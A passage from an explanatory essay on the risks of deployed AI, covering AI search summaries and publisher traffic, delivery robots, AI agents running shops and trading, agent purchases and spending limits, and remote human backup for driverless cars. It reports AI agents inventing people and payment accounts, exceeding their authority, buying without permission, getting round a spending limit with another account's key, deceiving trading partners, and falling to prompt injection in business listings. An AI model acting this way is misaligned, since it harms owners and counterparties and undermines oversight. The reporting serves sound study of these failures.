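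People with Overviews did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the missing clicks. They did not click less on advertisements either. In a survey at the end, people without Overviews were just as satisfied and found information just as easily. The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, so the percentages may differ for people on phones. The reduction also applies only to searches that trigger an Overview, about 42 percent of the total in this experiment, so a site's overall loss would be smaller.

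Links inside the Overviews replace few of the lost visits. They accounted for about 8 percent of clicks in the experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of a panel of 900 people in the United States for a month and found that people clicked these links on only about 1 percent of visits to pages with an Overview.

For Wikipedia, the estimated effect is much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, before and after Overviews reached American users in May 2024. Overviews were not yet standard in Germany or France. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 percent relative to the French,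 or roughly 100 million fewer visits a month. These figures come from a revision dated 27 October 2026. Before that revision, Xu and colleagues cited a decline of about 15 percent from the same study.

Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed Overviews on only some searches, so the effect on searches with an Overview was probably well above 5 percent. But the study was observational, and something else could have affected English readers in the same months. The result holds if any such disturbances were up to about 40 percent as large as the biggest one before the launch (35 percent in the French comparison). If they were equally large, the data would be consistent with no effect.

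Many publishers depend on advertising, and at least half the pages cited in Overviews carry display ads, according to Xu and colleagues. They mention a music site, Stereogum, that blames Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue, and a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90 percent. These are the worst cases, and in a survey of large publishers that they also cite, the median fall in traffic from Google was 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025.

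The least certain part is whether publishers then produce less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the feedback loop but did not measure it. They cite two studies in which people asked fewer questions and took part less on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared, and a third that found weak evidence of less editing on some Wikipedia articles. Chatbots can replace a forum entirely, so these results may overstate the effect of summaries in a search engine. But one study found that discussion in Reddit communities increased after exposure to Overviews, perhaps because Overviews cite Reddit so often. AI search may therefore change who writes for the web more than how much they write.

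AI now writes some of the pages that AI search tools cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through a tool that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16 percent of the sources as AI-generated. Detection tools make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. The audit covers one point in time, so it cannot show whether the share is rising or whether lost traffic is related to it.

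Still, AI-written pages could weaken the checks that AI search relies on. If five websites publish the same language model's mistake, a search system may find five pages that agree but all come from one source. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, more often than misinformation sites do. This blocking may leave unreliable publishers with a larger share of the pages that AI companies can collect, even if no reputable publisher closes down.

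On this evidence, AI search clearly takes visits from its sources. It is reasonable to fear that publishers will then cut coverage and that the answers will get worse, but this is unproven. No study has yet followed a group of publishers through all of these steps.

### Google's reply, its payments and the court

Google maintains that Overviews have increased "quality clicks", visits in which people stay on a site instead of leaving at once (Infobae, 2026). If so, fewer visits might be worth as much to a publisher as before. But Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no difference between the groups in how long people spent on the sites they clicked through to or in how often they left quickly.

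Google has also begun paying about 100 digital publishers in a trial, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Publishers earn money when their pages contribute "significantly" to an AI answer while the model is writing it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tests Paying Publishers For AI Answers Via Search Console*. They earn nothing if Google only links to a page or uses it to confirm a fact afterwards.

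Payments from Google's AI pilot range from more than $1 million a year for one participant to less than $1,000 over several months for some small sites. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Pilot Pays Some Sites Under 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* reports that several small and midsize sites receive less than 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue. If such a site had lost even 5 percent of its advertising revenue, the payments would replace less than 2 percent of the loss. Some larger publishers have not joined because they hope for better terms.

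The payments may change what people publish. Participants suspect that popular subjects with little coverage, such as anime and gaming, earn more. If they are right, the scheme could encourage good writers to fill those gaps, which would make AI search harder to manipulate. It could also attract people who mass-produce pages on any subject that pays. Google does not explain how it calculates the payments, so outsiders cannot tell which is more likely.

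Chegg, which sells help with homework, and Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, sued Google, arguing that it broke antitrust law by making publishers accept AI Overviews of their content if they wanted to stay in its search results. On 30 September 2026 the federal judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits. The companies' theory required an agreement in which Google promised traffic in exchange for content, but Mehta found that they had shown only an expectation of traffic, according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*.

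Mehta expressed some sympathy in the ruling for journalists and others whose work Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", in a passage quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. He did not find that publishers were unharmed, but left it to legislators to decide what to do about innovations that cause economic harm. Jason Kint, who heads a trade body for online publishers, replied that publishers had now tried the courts twice and that somebody with authority had to act.

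Britain's competition regulator favours letting publishers opt out of AI answers. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring back many visits. If ten gardening sites explain how to get rid of weeds and one opts out, Google can still write an AI Overview from the other nine, and the searcher has no need to click. A publisher that opts out alone keeps control of its work but has little else to gain.

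### Kicking, tipping and blocking robots

Some people react to delivery robots by physically attacking them. The Business Times reports that in the past year a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and beat one, a man in Miami tried to throw another off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement. The Sacramento video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", had nearly 2.5 million views. Serve had tried to prevent such attacks by giving its robots round white eyes and human names.

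Nobody knows how common attacks on delivery robots are. The Philadelphia police say they hear of one only if a person calls, and Serve's chief executive says the company very rarely calls them. Most deliveries go smoothly, but videos tend to show the ones that do not. Some attackers object to AI or fear for their jobs, while others want views online or are drunk or bored. In a survey of college students by Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist at La Salle University, one in five said they would consider kicking a delivery robot for $100.

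Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor of communication, doesn't damage the robots. She stands in front of them. In October 2026 Marvin, who is 78, was walking home from a flu shot in Philadelphia when she met an Uber Eats robot and blocked its way until a crowd gathered and somebody called the police. She refused to move, and officers arrested her and issued a citation for disorderly conduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. She told CNN she had assumed that she "had more rights than the robot did". (Pennsylvania law classes such robots as pedestrians, although they must give way to human ones.)

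Marvin had been doing this for months, usually for 10 or 15 minutes at a time, and she intends to continue. She argues that the robots threaten delivery workers' jobs, endanger pedestrians and carry cameras through public places. She also argues that she has a constitutional right to protest against companies where their machines operate, and that cities should not give up sidewalks to machines the way they long ago gave up streets to cars.

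Some elected officials share these concerns, including the mayor of Glendale, California, who has proposed a pause. Residents of one Chicago ward voted overwhelmingly against letting robots onto more of their streets. The companies reply that they consulted local groups before starting and that the robots bring benefits. Coco says it creates one engineering job for every ten robots, and that its robots' scans of the sidewalk help an app guide people with poor sight around obstacles. These replies don't address the objection that some residents were never asked whether a company could use the sidewalk, which would stand even if the robots never hit anyone.

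Protesters and vandals, like the teenagers in the pharmacy example, exploit the fact that the robots stop for people. Serve or Uber could program its robots to edge past people who block them. But the software would then have to distinguish someone like Marvin from a wheelchair user who has no room to move aside, and a mistake would harm the wheelchair user.

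## AI agents that buy, sell and deal with customers

An AI system can act against its owner's interests even if nobody attacks or exploits it. The pharmacy's purchasing agent bought two years' supply of cough syrup because the owner asked for low prices and did not mention long contracts. The fourth premise of the argument from testing to safety is that a system pursues what its owner wants, within the authority the owner gave it. Researchers have tested this premise by letting AI models run shops and trade with one another.

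### From answers to actions

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools. A tool is ordinary software the model can call, for example to search a catalogue, send an email or make a payment. The model receives a goal and a list of its tools, and writes a request to use one of them. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it.

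Delegated authority is what the owner allows the agent to do, which is often much less than its tools make possible. An agent with the owner's card details can buy anything the card can be used for, even if the owner only meant it to buy stamps. An agent can also stay within its authority and still serve the owner badly, for example by paying twice the normal price for the stamps.

A wrong action takes effect immediately, whereas a wrong answer usually does harm only after somebody relies on it, which leaves a chance to notice the mistake first. Some actions are also much harder to undo than others. A refund can reverse a payment, but a promise to a customer is harder to withdraw because the customer may already have acted on it and a court may hold the company to it. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, nobody can get it back.

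OpenAI's *Operator System Card* applies this idea to Operator, an earlier agent that used websites on people's behalf. OpenAI sorted tasks by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying the wrong shoes would be a nuisance, so Operator was supposed to ask the user before completing a purchase. OpenAI barred it from trading stocks at all.

### A small shop run by Claude

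In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

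Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a shop run by an AI agent, Claudius, lost money. The steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free from the staff fridge next to the shop.

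Customers talked Claudius into offering many discounts and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and later told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. But it found suppliers of unusual products quickly. It also refused requests for harmful substances, so a safety test consisting only of dangerous requests could have given it a good score.

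### What improved, and what didn't

In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a loss became rare. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. This led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before placing an order. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would check every purchase.

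Another change was much less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests for lenient treatment. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic notes that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Agents with the same weaknesses can miss the same errors, just as the delivery robot's sensors all missed the same sheet of glass.

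Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and its employees gradually tired of asking for discounts. So although the improvement is real, nobody can tell how much of it came from the better model.

Claudius still went beyond its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius and Cash were also ready to agree a price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal manipulated a similar machine they ran in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

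In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a budget of $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day and didn't at first tell applicants that their boss would be an AI. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the employees' pay, which limits the harm Luna can do to them.

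The shop had lost about $13,000 by spring, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and a visitor in September found it still losing money. These losses are weak evidence about Luna's skill, because new shops often lose money and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager for comparison. A dismissal in August is better evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote a policy on lateness, forgot it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and fired the worker only after someone reminded it.

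### Agents that trade with other agents

Project Vend was a single business with no control group. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested agents under controlled conditions in a simulated market. In the larger version of the market, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for restaurants, message them, receive offers and pay.

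The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus its price. They valued a suitable meal at twice the average price of its dishes and an unsuitable one at zero. If the dishes cost $12 on average, a suitable meal bought for $11 scores 24 − 11 = 13. The same meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores 0 − 11 = −11.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total score. They scored lower when they had to search for themselves, and lower still when the list of results was longer. When the list grew from 3 restaurants to 100, the total score fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

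Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. If real shopping agents behave this way, a business could gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its prices. However, taking the first offer costs the customer money only when a later one is better, so these percentages alone don't show how much customers would lose.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded the employees' real belongings for them without asking for approval. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the others Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the runs, Opus on average sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for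 $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. An owner's satisfaction is poor evidence that the agent served them well. Satisfied users of AI Overviews may likewise have received wrong answers.

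In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how agents treat their trading partners. They simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents bought and sold goods taken from eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, they copied each market, put another model in charge of 20 of the agents and ran the copy for another week. They tested five models in three markets under three sets of instructions, making 45 runs.

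Under ordinary instructions, all five models promised some items to more than one buyer. They did this with 71 items, and with 107 when the instructions added sales targets and deadlines. Part of the increase came from more trading, since the number of agreed deals also rose by about a third. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A few lines of ordinary code could reserve the item, and would prevent many double promises whichever model was selling.

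An agent can obey its owner and still be unsafe for others. In the third set of runs, agents were instructed to exploit other traders. The share of sellers' deals that both sides confirmed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described rose from 15 to 33 percent. With GPT-5.4 it rose from 14 to 55 percent, but with the newer GPT-5.5 only from 13 to 16 percent. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling things the agents had never had. Nearly all of this gain disappears if one assumes that buyers who inspect such items refuse them.

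### Lack of skill, missing instructions or divided loyalty

When Claudius sold a metal cube at a loss, it may have lacked the skill or information to work out a profitable price. Its instructions may have left out a requirement that mattered to the owner, such as not selling below cost. Or it may have identified the sale as bad for the shop but agreed anyway, because helping the customer conflicted with serving the owner. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by changing one factor at a time.

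| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill or information | Show the agent the cost and profit on every sale | It stops selling at a loss, even when customers plead |
| Missing instructions | Add a rule against selling below cost | It stops, with the same model and information |
| Conflict between customer and owner | Replace the chat with an order form, so that customers cannot plead | It stops, but starts again when the chat returns |

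Replacing the model is less informative because a better model might calculate more accurately, guess rules that the owner forgot to state, and resist pleading. An improvement would therefore fit all three explanations.

Nobody has published this full set of comparisons for Claudius, but the existing evidence suggests that all three explanations matter. Lack of skill or information probably explains many of the early losses, because Claudius did better once it could see its costs and had to research prices. Luna's forgotten policy is also a failure of skill, specifically memory.

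In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard that he already had. The best explanation is that the agent lacked information, since the interviews took less than ten minutes and the agents could not ask follow-up questions afterwards. A stronger model might have inferred that few people want two identical snowboards, but it would have had no way to tell that he already owned one.

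The conflict between the customers' interests and the owner's most likely explains why Cash kept approving refunds and credits even though it had announced a minimum profit margin of 50 percent. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to run the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This would also explain why Claudius went back to offering discounts, although it may simply have forgotten its own plan.

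Better models have reduced some of these failures. They find suppliers and set prices more effectively, and some are much harder to manipulate. In the Microsoft experiment, businesses could attempt prompt injection by adding text to their descriptions that was written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. This often diverted all payments from agents running on GPT-4o to those businesses, but had almost no effect on agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

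Progress on double promises is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 promised 16 items more than once, while the older GPT-5.4 did so with only 7, in a similar number of sales. Today's consumer agents run on newer models, which may do better.

### Agents that spend their users' money

In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the conversation. The user chooses which apps to connect and which actions to allow, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026). A Dot can order groceries or book a restaurant, and American subscribers can authorise purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

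Companies can buy customer-facing agents with similar controls. Presence, a product OpenAI (2026) introduced in July, lets these agents answer questions, take approved actions and refer cases to someone else when necessary.

OpenAI's Operator agent placed a $31.43 grocery order without permission after a user asked it to compare prices, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised to improve its safeguards.

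A $50 spending limit would have allowed this order, while a $25 limit would have blocked it along with many orders the user did want. Spending limits mainly reduce the size of a loss. They need to cover total spending as well as each purchase, or an agent could place the same $31.43 order ten times. In June, OpenAI and the card company Visa announced plans for spending caps and restrictions on where an agent can shop, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). A restriction on shops would probably not have helped here, because the user presumably wanted prices from that shop.

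Limits are more dependable when the agent can't get around them. AI Engineer (2026) describes a demonstration in which the payment company Stripe gave an agent a digital token worth up to $25, valid for 30 days at a single seller. Stripe enforces those terms itself, so they hold even if the model misreads a price. By contrast, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that a coding agent reached the limit of one account and then found the key to another, which charged for each use. The month's bill came to $812 against a set limit of $600. This is one user's unconfirmed report, but it illustrates why a limit must cover every way an agent can spend.

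Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, which should have stopped the grocery order. OpenAI described its approach as "encouraging the model to adhere" to this rule, so the protection depended partly on the same model whose mistakes it was meant to catch. Dots also check with the user before important actions, but are less likely to ask again for permission they already have, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Fewer requests may make people more likely to read each one carefully, but an agent could also wrongly treat permission for last week's groceries as covering this week's.

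An article in Fortune (2026) proposes that the shop also check the user's permission. The agent's provider would keep a digitally signed record of what the user had approved, and the shop would compare each order with it. If the record had allowed only price comparison, the shop would have blocked the $31.43 order, even though Operator had access to the user's account. The scheme would work only at shops that took part, and only if the record matched what the user meant.

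The purchase would have been easy to reverse in the first few minutes, before anyone packed the groceries. After delivery, a shop can't resell the milk. Visa would handle refunds and chargebacks under its plan with OpenAI. A chargeback returns a customer's money through the card network, but here it could make the shop pay for a mistake by OpenAI's software. A half-hour delay between the agent's order and the shop's acceptance would have given the user time to cancel, with little inconvenience to someone buying next week's food.

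A log could have let the user see the order in time to cancel it, though it would not have prevented the purchase. Dots now have a screen that shows their current and finished tasks and lets the user stop a task, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. A log could also help in a dispute by showing that the user had asked only for a comparison. For that purpose, ordinary software should record the requests and payments directly, because an agent's own notes can be wrong. Claudius's notes included a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

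## Human backup and its limits

The user whose AI agent ordered groceries without permission could have cancelled the order, but only by noticing it early enough. The fifth premise of the argument from testing to safety is that people correct a system's errors in time. For that to happen, someone has to notice the error, know what the system should have done, and be able to act before the harm occurs. Companies often reassure the public that there is a "human in the loop", but that phrase covers several different jobs.

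### Watching, advising, driving and checking

A supervisor watches a system continuously and must step in without being prompted. The driver of a car that steers and brakes itself, but is not fully autonomous, has this job. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) argues that taxi companies using such cars should tell passengers that the driver must monitor the car at all times and be ready to take control.

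A remote assistant gives information or advice to a machine that continues to drive itself. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's assistants wait in a pool for requests from the cars' software and do not watch particular cars. A request might be to check whether the car is clean or to suggest a way around an obstacle. The car therefore has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds.

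A remote driver controls the vehicle directly. Tesla allows this only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles an hour, according to its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on the findings, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 miles an hour, and more than 5 metres at 40.

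A user who reads an AI answer above a "check this" label has the least help in finding errors. Nothing shows which sentence is doubtful, and the user probably asked because they didn't know the answer.

| Backup | What the person must notice | What the person must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who watches | Trouble, without a prompt | How to take over safely | Often a second or two |
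| Remote assistant | The detail that the request is about | Local road rules and what the request means | Seconds, or longer if the vehicle can safely wait |
| Remote driver | Everything around the vehicle, through its cameras | How to drive despite a delay | Fractions of a second |
| User told to check | That a plausible answer may be wrong | Where to find a better source | Until the user acts on the answer |

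### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

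The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in which nobody crashed. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. A month earlier, Waymo had told regulators that it was recalling its software because of similar incidents.

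The car recognized enough to stop, which was correct. But its recognition was incomplete, since software that had confidently identified flashing lights and stop arms would not have needed to send the assistant a question. The question may have made matters worse because it combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It is also unclear whether the assistant could answer "I can't tell".

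The assistant was wrong about a plain fact, and nobody has established why. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and thought there was nothing to stop for. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection was to blame, or whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence. A slow connection seems unlikely because Waymo's typical one-way delay from its American centres is about 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms stayed out the whole time. The lack of an American licence also seems unlikely because the Waymo assistants who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines.

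That leaves the rule that allowed one person's answer to release the car. Suppose the car's software puts the chance of active signals at 90 percent, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. (Both figures are invented.) A "No" can then come about in two ways:

signals on, assistant wrong: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018

signals off, assistant right: 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098

The chance that the signals are on despite the "No" is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16 percent. That is far too high to drive past a bus that children are boarding, even though the assistant is right 98 times in 100. If the car needed a "No" from each of two assistants whose mistakes were unrelated, the chance would fall to about 0.4 percent. The benefit would be smaller if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

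Waymo told Markey that its software can reject an assistant's suggestions, and the other companies gave similar assurances. This safeguard should work well for a suggested path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way. It is much weaker when the car requests help with something its software could not resolve. In Austin the sensible fallback was to keep waiting, because an unnecessary wait behind a parked bus delays the car by a minute or so, whereas a wrong decision to go could kill a child. People who answer questions all day will sometimes get one wrong, so I expect changing the rule to help more than retraining the assistant.

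### Less practice as the machine improves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to an operator. The operator has to take over when the machine fails, but gets little practice while it works. She also pointed out that people cannot watch a display attentively for long when almost nothing happens on it. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

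Suppose a supervisor works 2,000 hours a year with a machine that needs rescuing once every 100 hours, or 20 times a year. With a better machine that needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours, the supervisor would perform one rescue every five years. Even if the lack of practice raised the supervisor's failure rate from 5 to 50 percent, failed rescues would drop from one a year to one every ten years, so the better machine would still be worth having. But a safety estimate that assumed the old 5 percent would understate failed rescues by a factor of ten.

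Evidence supports both parts of Bainbridge's argument. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The best recent evidence on lost practice comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

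Remote assistants should get less bored than supervisors, because they answer requests instead of watching a screen for trouble, but they can still become fatigued. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours at their desks, where software checks them for inattention.

Lack of practice is a bigger difficulty, because answering routine requests does little to prepare an assistant for rare ones. Waymo has a tool that lets specialist staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The company reports that its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. If the easy requests disappear first, those that remain will be harder. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months using recordings of real events, as Bainbridge's argument implies it should, but it publishes no error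 rates.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the number of requests means little because its cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan, which Markey also asked for and Waymo also withheld.

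### How often people check AI answers

Most people say they check AI output for mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said "always", and 24 percent said they rarely or never did. A quarter mentioned comparing the AI's answer with another source.

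People's behavior in search engines looks rather different from what they report in the survey. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which people clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. They clicked the summary's own links even less often. These figures suggest that most summaries go unchecked, but they do not contradict the survey. A person who checks one answer in twenty can honestly report checking "sometimes", many answers are too trivial to check, and some people check by running another search.

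Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey had checked the AI's answers at first but stopped as they came to trust it, much as Bainbridge's argument would predict. Others objected that checking defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. About 11 percent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking on that basis catches absurd answers, such as advice to put glue on pizza, but misses plausible errors, such as a wrong date.

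Links make AI search results easier to check, but they can also lead readers to trust a result without opening them. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding references raised people's trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or invented. The increase was greater among people with less education.

Most of the evidence on warning labels is about which wording people prefer. In the survey, people disliked vague statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred instructions such as "verify the results". Kelley and colleagues recommend clear advice on how to check, but they did not measure whether any wording led people to check. There is better evidence for highlighting that shows how confident the system is in its answer. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which such highlighting reduced people's reliance on wrong answers without slowing them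 down.

Suppose 9 of 100 answers are wrong and a user is willing to check 10. If every answer carries the same warning label, the user can't tell which to check and finds about one error on average. If highlighting instead marks 20 answers as doubtful, including 6 of the 9 wrong ones, the same ten checks within that group find three errors on average. However, the three errors left unmarked now look safer than before.

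### When many machines need help at once

On 31 August 2026 a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking the sidewalk. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a deployment error made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station. Any one of them could probably have taken the new route without getting in anyone's way. The blockage happened because they all went the same way together, which a test of a single robot would not reveal.

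Human backup is vulnerable to the same kind of event, because companies can afford it only by sharing a few people among many machines. The average number of assistants at work is:

vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request

If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help every two hours, they occupy about 8 human assistants (1,000 × 1/120). If a power cut makes each vehicle need one minute of help every five minutes, they occupy 200 (1,000 × 1/5).

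Now suppose the company has 10 assistants on duty, which is enough for a normal day. Together they can answer 10 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer only once every 100 minutes. A vehicle that needs help after every four minutes of driving would drive for four minutes and stand still for 96. Nearly the whole fleet would be stationary, even though every car worked as designed and every assistant answered correctly.

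Ordinary staffing plans work because vehicles usually need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. It does not publish how often its cars request help, so outsiders cannot work out how large a surge those assistants could handle.

### The San Francisco blackout

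On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

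The times below come from the company's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the position of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 14:18 | Firefighters set out for the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
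| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking firefighters, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports about the cars reach their peak |

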